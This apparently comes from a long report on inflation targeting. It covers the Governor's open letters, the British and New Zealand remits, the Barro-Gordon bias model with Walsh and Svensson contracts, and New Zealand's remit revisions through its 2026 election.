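The Governor's letter can come well after the inflation figure it explains. Bailey wrote in June about April's inflation (HM Treasury, 2025). In December 2025 he explained October's 3.6% after the ONS had published November's figure of 3.2%, as the Chancellor noted in HM Treasury's *CPI inflation* (2025). But in September 2025, Bailey (2025) wrote one day after the ONS released the August figure. With inflation still rising, the three-month rule should require another letter around the turn of the year.

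People read the letters differently depending on how often they come. If they had arrived about half the time, as Bean expected, they would have been routine reports from the start. After ten years without one, the 2007 letter looked more like an admission of failure. The recent run of letters has probably made each one less notable, which weakens whatever pressure the embarrassment once put on the Governor. Frequent explanations are still just as useful. The Bank told MPs that few other countries have a similar procedure.

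### The British and New Zealand designs compared

New Zealand's agreement and the British letter do the same job, but they divide power between the minister and the central bank differently.

| | New Zealand's agreement of March 1990 | Healey's letter of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | The Minister of Finance and the Governor | The Chancellor alone |
| How long it lasts | The Governor's term, unless both agree to change it | Until the next letter, usually about a year |
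| Range or point | A range of 0 to 2% | A point, 2% |
| Treatment of shocks | A list of events that could reopen the target | A general clause; the target stays the same |
| After a miss | The Minister could seek to remove the Governor for inadequate performance | The Governor writes an open letter and the Chancellor replies |

A sales tax rise might add 1.5 percentage points to inflation when other prices are rising by 2%. Under the 1990 agreement, the Minister and the Governor would have set a temporarily higher target. In Britain, the target would stay at 2% while inflation ran at 3.5% for a year. The committee could decide not to respond to the tax's direct effect, and the Governor would write roughly four letters explaining why.

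With a list, people know in advance which price rises the central bank will tolerate and which it will not, such as those caused by large pay settlements in New Zealand. But nobody can list every shock beforehand, and the thresholds in the 1990 agreement left room for arguments over measurement. The British clause covers a pandemic or a war without any change to the remit. It relies more on the committee's judgement, because the Chancellor does not have to approve a temporary miss and comments only after the committee has decided how to respond.

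The penalty for missing the target was harsher in New Zealand, where the Governor had agreed to the target in writing and could lose the job over it. A British Governor has no right to refuse the Chancellor's target, but only has to explain a miss.

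## Why would a government fix a target and give up the means, and has it improved results?

When Gordon Brown handed control of interest rates to the Bank of England in 1997, he gave up a power that might have helped him before an election. Lower interest rates raise output and employment within months, while most of the extra inflation arrives a year or two later. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott had argued in 1977 that governments would do better without this power, and Robert Barro and David Gordon developed the argument in 1983. According to this argument, even a government that wants exactly what its citizens want will produce too much inflation if it can choose its policy after people have agreed their wages.

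### The inflation bias

In the standard model, unions and firms first agree wages for the coming year, based on the inflation rate they expect, πᵉ. A shock, ε, then raises or lowers output. Shocks average zero over time. The policymaker sees the shock and chooses the inflation rate, π. Real central banks affect inflation only indirectly, by setting interest rates, but the model leaves that step out.

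If inflation turns out higher than people expected, firms sell at higher prices while paying the wages they had already agreed. This makes labour cheaper relative to what they sell, so they hire and produce more. Output, measured as a percentage above or below its normal level, is a(π − πᵉ) + ε, where a is how strongly output responds to surprise inflation. Expected inflation has no such effect, because wages already allow for it.

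The policymaker tries to keep this loss as small as possible:

½(π − π∗)² + ½λ(a(π − πᵉ) + ε − k)²

The first term is the loss when inflation departs from its best rate, π∗. The second is the loss when output departs from the level the policymaker wants, which is k per cent above normal. The weight λ is how much output matters relative to inflation. Economists usually justify a positive k by saying that taxes and monopolies hold normal output below what would be best for society, though a government that just wants a boom would behave the same way.

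By the time the policymaker acts, wages are fixed and so is πᵉ. The loss is smallest where a little more inflation would do as much harm through the first term as it would do good through the second:

(π − π∗) + λa(a(π − πᵉ) + ε − k) = 0

People who set wages can work this out too. They do not know the coming shock, but it averages zero, so ε drops out of their forecast. Their forecast is also right on average, so the surprise, π − πᵉ, drops out as well. What remains is:

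πᵉ = π∗ + λak

The last term, λak, is the inflation bias. Suppose the best inflation rate is 2%, λ is 0.5, a is 1 and the policymaker wants output 2% above normal, so k is 2. The bias is 0.5 × 1 × 2, or one percentage point. People expect 3% inflation and get 3% on average, and output is no higher than normal.

The policymaker would prefer 2%, but a promise of 2% does not survive. The table compares three outcomes in a year without shocks.

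| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policymaker keeps a promise of 2% | 2% | 2% | 0 | 1.0 |
| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 2% | 2.67% | 0.67% | 0.67 |
| People expect the policymaker to break it | 3% | 3% | 0 | 1.5 |

If people believe the promise, the policymaker does best by breaking it. If people then expected inflation of 2.67%, the best choice would be 2.89%, and expectations would keep rising until they reached 3%. At that rate, inflation does enough harm that the policymaker no longer wants to raise it. The outcome is worse than if the policymaker had kept the promise, even though nobody has made a mistake.

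As Debelle pointed out in his London speech, this problem does not by itself call for an independent central bank. A fixed rule would also solve it, and any government agency could follow the rule mechanically. But a fixed rule handles shocks badly. Suppose a bad year would take output 1.5% below normal. A policymaker with discretion lets inflation rise from 3% to 3.5%, which limits the fall in output to 1%. A law that always held inflation at 2% would remove the bias, but output would fall by the full 1.5%.

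Some economists doubt that central banks try to surprise people. Bennett McCallum of Carnegie Mellon University traced the bias to timing instead. Output responds to looser policy long before inflation does, so an impatient policymaker gets the extra output first and gives less weight to the inflation that follows. In *The Rationale for Independent Monetary Policy* (2010), McCallum noted that economists of nearly every school accept this difference in speed, though they disagree about its cause. His explanation requires only that voters or ministers care more about this year than about the year after next.

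### Walsh's penalty and Svensson's lower target

In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who cared less about output, relative to inflation, than society did. In the example, a banker with a λ of 0.25 would halve the bias and bring average inflation down to 2.5%. But that banker would also do less to protect output in bad years, so the 1.5% shock would reduce output by 1.2% instead of 1%.

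Carl Walsh, an economist at the University of California, Santa Cruz, found a way to avoid that trade-off. Walsh (1995), in *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers*, treated the government as an employer and the central banker as an employee whose reward depends on realised inflation. Suppose the banker loses t for every percentage point of inflation. The condition for the best choice becomes:

(π − π∗) + λa(a(π − πᵉ) + ε − k) + t = 0

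Expected inflation is now π∗ + λak − t. If the government sets t equal to λak, the bias disappears. In the example, t is 1 and average inflation falls to 2%. The penalty rises by the same amount with each point of inflation, so it does not change how the banker trades inflation against output when a shock hits. In the bad year, inflation rises by half a point, as before, and output falls by only 1%.

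Lars Svensson, a Swedish economist, showed in *Optimal Inflation Targets, "Conservative" Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* (1997) that a government could get the same result without a penalty scheme by giving the bank a target below the inflation rate that society wants. If the government assigns a target of π∗ − λak, the bias brings inflation back up to π∗. In the example, the bank would aim for 1% and produce 2%. A lower target is algebraically equivalent to a penalty. Lowering the target by t turns the first term of the loss into ½(π − π∗ + t)², which expands to the original term, plus t for each point of inflation above π∗, plus a constant that affects no decision.

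| Arrangement | Average inflation | Inflation in the bad year | Output in the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discretion | 3% | 3.5% | −1% |
| Fixed rule of 2% | 2% | 2% | −1.5% |
| Rogoff's banker (λ of 0.25) | 2.5% | 2.8% | −1.2% |
| Walsh's penalty | 2% | 2.5% | −1% |
| Svensson's 1% target | 2% | 2.5% | −1% |

Svensson thought a low target might be easier to introduce than a contract, because several countries already had inflation targets. But with a low target, the bank misses by a full point in an average year. A Governor who had to explain such misses in open letters would seem to be failing while doing what the government intended. British Chancellors seem instead to have announced the rate they wanted, since inflation has averaged 2.5% since 1997, close to targets of 2.5% and then 2%.

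Both remedies also assume that the government knows what its central banker cares about. Walsh's result holds only if the banker weighs output against inflation as society does. The Bank of England paper *Incentive schemes for central bankers under uncertainty* finds that when the government is unsure of the banker's preferences, the penalty works better than the low target, because inflation varies considerably more under the target.

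### How far New Zealand's agreement was such a contract

David Caygill and Don Brash signed New Zealand's first agreement five years before Walsh published his contract, so they cannot have been applying it. But the ideas behind the bias were already circulating. *Transparent Monetary Policy*, a history of inflation targeting in New Zealand, calls the framework "essentially the Barro-Gordon solution", although the inflation-averse central banker it then describes is closer to Rogoff's.

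Walsh (1995) thought New Zealand had come closer to a performance contract than any other country he examined. In *Is New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989 an Optimal Central Bank Contract?*, he classed the Act as a dismissal rule. The best rule of this kind removes the Governor whenever inflation exceeds a critical level, and adjusts that level for supply shocks and errors in the price index. The policy targets agreement made roughly those adjustments through its clauses on import prices, natural disasters and flaws in the CPI.

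New Zealand attached no pay penalty to inflation, but a threat of dismissal can work much like one. Suppose a Governor loses the job if inflation exceeds 2%, and luck moves inflation by up to 1.5 points in either direction, with every outcome equally likely. A Governor who aims for 1% has about a 17% chance of dismissal. The chance rises to about 27% with an aim of 1.3%, and to about 37% with an aim of 1.6%. Each extra 0.3 points adds ten percentage points of risk, so the expected penalty grows in a straight line, as Walsh's contract requires.

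In practice the threat was much weaker than this. The Act let the Minister judge the Governor's performance, but the Bank itself calculated how much inflation to excuse. When Walsh (1995) wrote *Recent Central-Bank Reforms and the Role of Price Stability*, the Bank was forecasting that CPI inflation would pass 3% in 1995 but that its own measure of "underlying" inflation would peak at 1.9%, just under the 2% limit. Walsh took this as a sign that the Bank could get around the Act's careful provisions on accountability. Underlying inflation exceeded 2% anyway, in the year to June 1995 and again in three quarters of 1996. *The Role of Forecasting in Meeting Inflation Targets* (Christainsen 1997) puts the largest breach at 0.3 points. Brash nevertheless signed another agreement in December 1996. The threat may still have deterred larger breaches, though this can't be observed.

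Walsh also found that the contract is weaker if it can be renegotiated. A government that can agree a new target with the Governor has a reason to set the critical inflation rate too high, which brings back some of the bias the contract was meant to remove.

Even a strict minister would have found the Governor's performance hard to judge, because current inflation reflects past decisions. Svensson (1996), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting*, suggested judging the central bank by its forecast of inflation two years ahead, because it can bring that forecast into line with the target by changing interest rates today. This only helps if the forecasts are accurate. Christainsen compared 13 of the Reserve Bank's forecasts, each made six quarters ahead between 1992 and 1995, with actual inflation and found an average error of half a percentage point. He considered this encouraging, but 12 of the 13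 forecasts were too low, so a minister relying on them would have thought policy tighter than it was.

Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini, who extended Walsh's contract in 1993, have since interpreted the penalty more loosely, so that it can be a loss of reputation, for instance when outsiders publish a critical review. *Optimal Contracts and Inflation Targets Revisited* (Persson and Tabellini, 2024) gives the example of Sweden, whose parliament has commissioned four long reviews of its central bank, some led by former central bankers from abroad. Norway has commissioned a review every year for more than two decades. On this reading, the British open letter is also a penalty, though a mild one, because the Governor writes the assessment himself.

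They also explained why real arrangements look like targets rather than Walsh's simple charge on inflation. The ideal charge depends on the size of the bias, which changes with the economy's normal level of output, and no minister can verify that level. The best contract that doesn't rely on knowing it adds a penalty for missing a target in either direction. This is a compromise, because a heavier penalty suppresses the bias more reliably but also discourages the bank from letting inflation move when a supply shock makes that sensible.

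In their model, the bias can reverse in countries where interest rates sometimes fall to zero, because a central bank whose rate is stuck there would like people to expect more inflation. They calculated that if rates were at zero a quarter of the time, the best target in normal times would be about 2.5% instead of 2%. They did not think this justified a large change in existing targets.

### McCallum's objection

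Walsh's contract assumes that the government will enforce it. McCallum's *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) argued that this begs the question, because the government is the party with the motive to surprise people with inflation. Contracts between governments and central banks do not remove that temptation, McCallum wrote, but "merely relocate it". If the government cannot be trusted to keep inflation at 2%, there is no obvious reason to trust it to punish a central banker who delivers 3%.

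Walsh answered that a government finds it harder to change an institution than a policy, especially if it has to do so publicly. Giordani and Spagnolo (2001) gave some of the reasons in *Constitutions and Central Bank Independence*. Political institutions can delay the rewriting of a contract, reduce what a government would gain from it or prevent it entirely. Giordani and Spagnolo considered the European Central Bank a credible case, and it rests on a treaty that its member states would have to amend together.

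Suppose, in the example, that people expect 2% inflation and the government privately tells the central banker to ignore the penalty. The government's loss falls from 1 to 0.67. If it has to announce the change before unions and firms agree wages, they will expect 3% inflation, and its loss rises to 1.5. The gain comes entirely from surprise, so a government that has to announce the change in advance has little reason to make it.

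This answer is less convincing once wages are set. A minister who publishes a looser target halfway through the wage round still surprises people who cannot renegotiate until the following year. To deter the minister, something else must then outweigh the gain, such as embarrassment in Parliament or higher interest rates on government debt. The British arrangement depends more on these deterrents, because the Chancellor does not need the Governor's signature.

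McCallum's second, deeper objection is that nothing forces a central bank to aim for more output than the economy can sustain. A bank that understands the model can see that trying brings only inflation, and can stop. In the algebra, k is then zero, and so is the inflation bias. The bank can still respond to shocks, because average inflation does not depend on how strongly policy reacts to them. Persson and Tabellini accept that central banks may have learned this lesson since the 1970s. If so, an instruction to keep inflation at 2% and support growth only as far as that allows may work by telling officials not to chase extra output, without a finely judged penalty.

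Although McCallum had doubts about contracts, in 2010 he recommended something close to a remit. He proposed that Congress choose a price index and assign the Federal Reserve the technical job of keeping inflation, as measured by that index, at or near zero.

### New Zealand's disinflation

In theory, a convincing commitment to a new inflation target should let inflation fall without a recession, because people who believe the target will lower their wage and price demands at once. New Zealand was the first real test of this prediction.

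Inflation fell quickly and was inside the target range by 1991, well ahead of the deadline, McDermott and Williams report. But the disinflation caused a significant recession, according to Christainsen, and unemployment passed 10%. This suggests that the public did not believe what the government said in March 1990.

The Reserve Bank's own quarterly survey also showed that people's forecasts of inflation over the next 12 months came down only after actual inflation had. Andreas Fischer and Adrian Orr, who later became Governor, found no sign that the Act or the Bank's announcements had affected expectations of monetary conditions. Debelle concluded in 1994 that the reform had not reduced the economic cost of bringing inflation down. Svensson found that people did not believe the target until the middle of 1992, after inflation had been in the range for more than six months. Walsh, who reviewed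 all this work, wrote that the Bank seemed to have had to "earn" lower expectations.

Michael Hutchison found one piece of evidence on the other side. When he compared the public's expectations with the Reserve Bank's forecasts instead of with actual inflation, the average gap narrowed after the Act. Inflation had fallen faster than the Bank predicted, so people may have believed the Bank and still been surprised, which would make them look more sceptical than they were. Even so, if the Act made disinflation less painful, the effect was too small to spare the country a deep recession.

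Researchers find it hard to say how much of the recession was due to monetary policy, because New Zealand was changing so much else at the time. In 1991, for instance, Parliament took away legal privileges from trade unions, and wage growth slowed. Christainsen notes that the Reserve Bank could not tell how much of that slowdown came from the new law and how much from weaker inflation.

Critics also blame the framework for a later recession. In 1997 and 1998 a financial crisis in Asia hit the exports of both Australia and New Zealand, but only New Zealand's economy shrank. John Q (2011), in *Inflation targets and central bank independence*, a post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, called New Zealand's approach to monetary policy "a disaster" and credited Australia's more flexible central bank with avoiding a recession there. McDermott and Williams partly agree, but they attribute some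 of the damage to two summers of drought. The Reserve Bank had also begun steering policy by an index that combined interest rates with the exchange rate, which probably made the fall in output worse. On their account, the error lay in this instrument, which the Bank had chosen itself and could drop, as it did in March 1999, without asking the Minister for a new target.

### Britain before and after 1997

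British inflation averaged 7.3% a year between 1967 and 1997 and has averaged 2.5% since, according to the Treasury Committee. Prices double about every ten years at 7.3% and about every 28 years at 2.5%.

The comparison overstates the reform's effect. The earlier period includes the oil shocks of the 1970s and the long effort to bring inflation down afterwards. Inflation had already fallen a long way before Brown's announcement, while Chancellors were still setting interest rates. They had been working to a published target since October 1992, so even the effect of having a target is hard to separate from the recovery from a recession. In the later period, cheap imports from China held down prices throughout the rich world, as Debelle noted.

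Financial markets offer a cleaner test because investors react to news within hours. The British government sells both ordinary bonds and bonds whose payments rise with prices. The gap between their yields reflects the inflation investors expect, plus a premium for the risk that they are wrong. Mark Spiegel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that the long-term gap narrowed by roughly half a percentage point after the reform was announced on 6 May 1997. Stanley Fischer, then Vice Chair of the Federal Reserve, likewise said in his speech *Central bank independence* (2015) that researchers had linked the reform to lower expected inflation and lower risk premiums in Britain.

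Half a point is a large move for one announcement. Investors learned that day that Brown would no longer decide how to meet the inflation target. Little else about monetary policy had changed, since Britain already had a target and he was not proposing a stricter one. But Labour had just returned to office after 18 years in opposition, and investors may partly have been revising their view of the party.

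In a 2010 paper, Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson tested the reform in a different way, by checking whether ordinary economic news, such as a surprising jobs figure, changed expectations of inflation many years ahead. If people trust the central bank to return inflation to target, this month's news should not change what they expect inflation to be in ten years' time. In Britain these expectations responded to news before 1997 but not afterwards. They responded strongly in the United States, where the Federal Reserve was independent but had no numerical target, and did not respond in Sweden, which had one.

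British inflation expectations also stayed steady when inflation remained above target from mid-2010 to mid-2012. Pay grew more slowly than prices, so real wages fell significantly. Debelle thought that in earlier decades expectations would very probably have risen with inflation. He attributed the difference partly to the Bank's independence, but could not separate its effect from that of the target.

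The past five years have been a much harder test, with inflation mostly above target and a peak of 11.1% in October 2022. No remit could have kept energy prices down after Russia invaded Ukraine. Inflation also passed 9% in the United States and 10% in the euro area, where central banks choose their own targets, so the British episode is weak evidence against having politicians set the target. It does show that inflation can miss a clear target for years even with an independent committee.

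### Comparisons between countries

Looking at many countries should help to separate the effect of a target from the luck of a particular decade. In a study first published in 2003, Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan compared inflation, output and interest rates in 20 rich countries before and after seven of them adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s. The seven improved, and their average inflation fell further than that of the other 13.

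But the seven had also started from a worse position. Countries with unusually high inflation tend to improve whatever they do, because some of what made them unusual was bad luck. If one country's inflation falls from 9% to 2% and another's from 5% to 2%, the first has improved more, but both end at the same rate. After allowing for the starting points, Ball and Sheridan found no evidence that targeting had improved results.

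The study shows only that other routes to low inflation worked about as well as targets in the 1990s. Seven countries with targets are too few to detect a modest benefit. Several of the other 13 were cutting inflation to qualify for the euro, and others had central banks with long records of low inflation, so few lacked an anchor. Michael Woodford, a Columbia University economist who favours explicit targets, took a compatible view in *Inflation Targeting and Optimal Monetary Policy*, where he called the stronger emphasis on controlling inflation "a worldwide trend" that was not limited to countries with targets.

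The evidence for independence is somewhat better, but it has a similar weakness. A 2008 review by Alex Cukierman of about 25 years of research, cited by Stanley Fischer, found that countries whose central banks were more independent in practice had lower inflation, without significantly more volatile output. Cukierman also warned that it was unclear which caused which. A public that hates inflation may both protect its central bank and insist on stable prices. The Mercatus Center's *The Myth of Central Bank Independence* is more sceptical, arguing that legal independence predicts inflation poorly and that stable prices depend more on how much priority a society gives them.

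### What political target-setting itself contributed

Most of this evidence is about having a target or an independent central bank, and New Zealand and Britain eventually had both. Whether it matters that a minister chose the target is a separate question. The countries that Gürkaynak, Levin and Swanson studied combine these features in different ways.

| Country and period | Who chose the numerical target | Who set interest rates | Did distant inflation expectations move with the news? |
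|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1992–97 | The Chancellor | The Chancellor | Yes |
| Britain after 1997 | The Chancellor | The central bank | No |
| Sweden | The central bank | The central bank | No |
| United States before 2012 | Nobody | The central bank | Yes |

Inflation expectations were not steady when a minister set both the target and interest rates, or when an independent central bank had no numerical target. They were steady in Britain and Sweden when those countries had both a numerical target and an independent central bank, although a minister set the target in Britain and the central bank set it in Sweden. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, but the pattern gives no reason to think that a minister's target is more or less believable than a central bank's.

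A larger comparison also suggests that governments lose little by keeping the choice of target. Ed Balls, who had helped plan the Bank of England's independence as Brown's adviser, later tested the idea with Howat and Stansbury. They wrote in a VoxEU column that they had compared advanced economies, measuring operational independence separately from political independence, which includes control over the central bank's objectives and over who runs it. Debelle reports that the link between operational independence and low inflation survived the addition of 20 years of data. Balls and his colleagues found no empirical support for political independence, according to the IEA, a free-market think tank in London. In *Central Bank Independence Revisited*, they therefore recommend that politicians set the mandate and appoint the officials but leave operations alone.

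Balls had an obvious interest in the result, and his measure combines goals and appointments, which may have different effects. *(In)dependent Central Banks* (Ioannidou, Lambert and colleagues, 2025) used biographies, press coverage and expert opinion to judge why governments had chosen particular governors since the 1980s. Political appointments became more common, particularly after reforms meant to protect central banks from interference, and were associated with less independence in practice and worse economic results. Some governments seem to have used appointments to regain control they had given up in law. Outsiders can monitor a published target much more easily than the reasons behind an appointment.

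Another reason not to let central bankers choose their own goal is economic. Rogoff argued that society gains by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. Walsh added that, by the same logic, this banker would gain by handing policy to someone even stricter. A central banker who can choose the standard for judging performance will therefore choose inflation alone, however much the public cares about jobs. Walsh thought this might explain why central bankers were asking for narrower mandates. If he is right, the benefit of a minister's target should appear in steadier output and employment, and studies that look only at average inflation will miss it.

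Persson and Tabellini add that a bank that writes its own target can also make it vague, which weakens enforcement. In 2020 the Federal Reserve announced that it would aim for 2% inflation on average but did not say over what period. When inflation rose soon afterwards, investors could not tell whether the Fed was making up for earlier low inflation, as it had said it would, or had reacted too late. Persson and Tabellini conclude that whoever delegates the task should write the target, but that a target has little force without a regular procedure for judging the results.

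The most direct evidence that a politically agreed number matters comes from New Zealand in 2002. A new agreement between the Minister and the Governor raised the bottom of the target range from zero to 1% and left the top at 3%, which raised the midpoint by half a percentage point. Research at the Reserve Bank, cited by McDermott and Williams, found that people's long-run inflation expectations rose immediately. In the early 1990s, New Zealanders had waited for inflation to fall before they believed the target.

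## How have politicians used the power to rewrite the target?

In 2002, New Zealand's Minister of Finance and a new central bank Governor agreed on a higher inflation target range seven weeks after a general election. A minister who wanted to use the target for electoral gain would more likely have raised it some months before the election, because looser policy raises output and jobs first and prices later. Ministers might also want to loosen a target that the central bank is about to miss. The dates and wording of past revisions in New Zealand and Britain give a rough test of whether ministers have done either.

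### New Zealand's nine revisions

Most of the changes below appear in the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's *History of the Remit and policy targets agreement*. Ministers and Governors sometimes renewed the agreement without changing the inflation range, as they did on 16 December 1992.

| Date | Change | Time since the last general election |
|---|---|---|
| 19 December 1990 | Deadline for reaching 0–2% moves from the end of 1992 to the end of 1993 | 8 weeks |
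| 10 December 1996 | Range becomes 0–3% | 8 weeks |
| 16 December 1999 | Bank must try to avoid unnecessary instability in output, interest rates and the exchange rate | 3 weeks |
| 17 September 2002 | Range becomes 1–3%, on average over the medium term | 7 weeks |
| September 2012 | Bank must focus on the 2% midpoint | 10 months |
| March 2018 | Employment becomes an objective | 6 months |
| March 2021 | Committee must assess its effect on house prices | 4 months |
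| June 2023 | House prices move from the Remit's objectives to the Charter | 32 months |
| 20 December 2023 | Employment objective removed | 10 weeks |

Eight of New Zealand's nine revisions came in the year after an election. The country votes about every three years, so only roughly three would have if the dates were random. The exception, in June 2023, came four months before an election but did not change the inflation target.

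New ministers account for much of this pattern. Ruth Richardson, Michael Cullen, Grant Robertson and Nicola Willis each changed the text within six months of becoming finance minister. The revisions of 2002 and 2012 came when Alan Bollard and Graeme Wheeler were appointed Governor, because the law required new targets with each appointment.

Richardson and Don Brash kept the 0–2% inflation range but gave the Bank an extra year to reach it (New Zealand Gazette, *Government Appointments and Policy Agreement*, 1991). This could have helped her government at the following election, due by late 1993. The original deadline fell well before the election and the new one just after it, so the Bank could have run an easier policy during the campaign. It didn't need the extra year, because inflation was inside the range by 1991.

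The 1996 revision fits the second suspicion better. Inflation, on the Bank's own measure, had narrowly breached the 2% ceiling in 1995 and 1996. That December, Brash and the Minister, Bill Birch, raised the ceiling to 3% in the agreement reproduced in the New Zealand Gazette's *Policy Targets Agreement*. None of those breaches would have counted under the new ceiling. But Birch's National Party had fought the October election under the old ceiling, when a looser one might have helped it. The party agreed to the change while forming a coalition with New Zealand First, a populist party led by Winston Peters. The Reserve Bank says the range was widened to gain flexibility in managing trade-offs, which is a respectable reason, though the change also suited both signatories.

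Both changes to the range raised its midpoint, from 1% to 1.5% in 1996 and to 2% in 2002. The Reserve Bank's history describes the second change as a narrowing, and the range did become narrower. At 1% a year, prices rise by about 10% in a decade, and at 2% by about 22%. The 2002 agreement, which Scoop's *New Reserve Bank Policy Targets Agreement* prints in full, also relaxed the timing. The 1996 agreement applied the range to each 12-month increase in prices, with exceptions for listed shocks. The 2002 agreement applied it to future inflation "on average over the medium term", so a year at 3.5% could be consistent with the target if inflation was lower in other years.

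This upward drift is weak evidence of opportunism. New Zealand started with an unusually strict target and ended with the 2% that many rich countries use. The government also had little to gain from surprising people in 2002, because their long-run inflation expectations rose at once. In 2012 the new agreement required the Bank to focus on the 2% midpoint. The Bank had already been aiming for 2%, but it reports that putting this in the agreement did more to keep expectations at that level.

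### Employment and house prices

After 2002, politicians argued mainly about what the document should say besides the inflation range. Employment had first appeared as a reason for keeping prices stable, and neither the 1996 nor the 2002 agreement told the Bank to pursue it directly. The 1996 agreement described stable prices as monetary policy's best contribution to growth and jobs. The 2002 agreement named full employment as an aim of the government's economic policy, which price stability would support.

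Cullen's change in 1999 was closer to an instruction. In the joint statement by Cullen and Brash (1999), *New Policy Targets Agreement*, Cullen said the government did not want to repeat the mid-1990s, when a sharp rise in the New Zealand dollar had hurt exporters. Brash said, "I did not seek this change", but he welcomed it as a description of how policy was already evolving. He was in the middle of a term and could have refused to sign, but a Governor has little reason to veto a sentence he can accept, particularly when the government asking for it has just won an election.

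Before the 2017 election, Labour promised to give the Bank an employment goal, according to investingLive's *More NZ headlines* (2017). Robertson and Adrian Orr added the goal to the last Policy Targets Agreement in 2018, and Parliament then wrote it into the Act. The inflation range stayed the same. *RBNZ Policy Targets Agreement signing and Reserve Bank Act Review*, from the commercial bank ASB, predicted little effect on interest rates.

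In 2021, as house prices climbed, the government amended the Remit to make the Monetary Policy Committee assess how its decisions affected the government's policy of making house prices more sustainable. The amendment set no numerical target, according to Central Banking's *New Zealand opposition leader says he would end dual mandate*. The Reserve Bank then conducted its first five-yearly review of the Remit, which included two public consultations. In June 2023 the Minister followed the Bank's advice and moved house prices to the Charter. The committee still had to discuss house prices, but they were no longer one of its objectives.

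That Remit lasted six months. Christopher Luxon, the National Party's leader, had promised in opposition to remove the employment objective, and his coalition did so within weeks of taking office. Scoop's *Government Renews RBNZ Focus On Inflation* reports the government's explanation that the Act had not ranked the two objectives, which raised the risk of a policy mistake. According to Newshub (2023), officials had advised Willis, the new finance minister, to issue a new Remit and leave the Act alone. They thought this would restore the focus on prices and keep the system "stable and enduring", but she changed both the Remit and the Act.

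The choice affects how easily a later government can undo the decision. A minister can rewrite a Remit after taking the Bank's advice, but bringing back employment as a statutory objective now needs another Act, which gives the single objective some protection. The officials still had a point, because Parliament had now changed the Bank's basic purpose twice in five years. If each new government changes the law, an objective set in statute is no more stable than one set by letter.

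The change was less substantial than the argument about it suggested. Under the new Remit, the committee was still expected to avoid unnecessary volatility in employment, among other variables. The Bank's chair, Neil Quigley, told MNI that the amendment was consistent with the Bank's past advice.

### The 2026 election

By June 2026 the Reserve Bank expected higher energy prices from the Iran war to push inflation to 4.3%. It also forecast unemployment of 5.4% for at least a year, as Reuters' *RBNZ's inflation focus tested as rate hikes risk stoking jobs crisis* reported. Labour said it was seriously considering bringing back the employment objective, and in August interest.co.nz's *Labour promises return to dual RBNZ monetary policy mandate* reported that the party had pledged to do so.

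Peters agreed with Labour on this, although his party, New Zealand First, was in the Luxon government that removed the objective. It had also been in government with Labour when the objective was added. In interest.co.nz's *RBNZ's mandate gets political*, he called the removal a "dead rat" he had been made to swallow, and said he would raise the subject in the next coalition talks. He complained that the Governor would lose her job over inflation but not if 100,000 other people lost theirs. Parliament had abolished inflation as a ground for dismissal in 2018.

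Luxon and Willis defended the single objective. Richardson also defended it, more than 35 years after she signed the agreement that gave Brash an extra year. *Ruth calls it straight* (Farrar, 2026) quoted a column in which Richardson called the proposed change "sheer monetary policy vandalism". She argued that with one goal, anyone can check whether inflation stayed near target. She also argued that workers and investors will expect higher inflation if they suspect the Bank of tolerating it for the sake of jobs.

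Specialists disagreed about whether the wording would alter interest rates. BusinessDesk's *Reserve Bank dual mandate not expected to move interest rate dial* reported that economists expected it to make little difference. Chlöe Swarbrick, the Green Party's co-leader, said three successive heads of the Bank had told her it made little difference to their own decisions. But Faraz Syed, an economist at Citi, told Reuters that with an employment objective the Bank would have struggled to justify raising rates. Paul Conway, the Bank's chief economist, also thought a different remit would mean a different path for rates, though he could not say how different.

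These views can be reconciled. In an ordinary recession, inflation and employment are both low, so either version of the remit calls for lower rates. The wording matters when an energy shock raises prices while jobs are already scarce, as in 2026. Such shocks are uncommon, so an economist could be right that the objective makes little difference in most years but underestimate its effect in this one. Even this year the effect may be modest, because the Bank had decided against a rate rise in May under the single objective. Reuters called that decision the closest in the Bank's history.

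The election on 7 November did not settle the matter. Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) reports that the final count left Luxon's coalition without a majority. Inquisitr's *New Zealand PM Luxon's coalition falls a seat short of majority* (2026) gives National 40 seats, its free-market partner ACT 13 and New Zealand First 12, a total of 65 out of 130. The other parties also have 65 seats between them, including seven for the centrist Opportunity Party. Luxon therefore needs both Opportunity and Peters, who has already said what he wants to discuss.

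Luxon was still caretaker prime minister on 30 November, when Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, judged a new government unlikely before the new year. No new minister was yet in office to change the Remit's objectives or promise to keep them. Willis lost her place in Parliament on the provisional count, Manhire (2026) reported in *Who won the 2026 election?*, so even a returning coalition will probably have a new finance minister. The Bank has avoided taking sides. Thomson (2026), in *RBNZ chief economist values greater freedom to share policy views*, reported that Conway described it in October as flexible about a possible change.

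### Britain's steadier number

British Chancellors have changed the numerical inflation target once since 1997, but they changed it more often while they still set interest rates themselves. The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023) reports that the government adopted a long-term aim of 2% inflation or less in 1992. Three years later Kenneth Clarke, then Chancellor, replaced it with "2.5 per cent or less", to apply beyond the spring of 1997, by which time he had to face an election. This is the clearest British case of loosening the target ahead of an election, although it came almost two years before the vote. Gordon Brown kept the figure in 1997 but dropped "or less", which made the target symmetric.

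In December 2003 Brown cut the inflation target from 2.5% to 2%, but he also changed the index from retail prices excluding mortgage interest (RPIX) to the CPI, which usually rises more slowly. Together the changes loosened the target for the time being. At the end of that year inflation was about 2.5% on the old index and about 1.3% on the new one, so the Bank went from being on target to being 0.7 points below it. The next election was 17 months away. If Brown hoped for lower interest rates, he did not get them. The Monetary Policy Committee raised rates in February 2004 and several more times that year.

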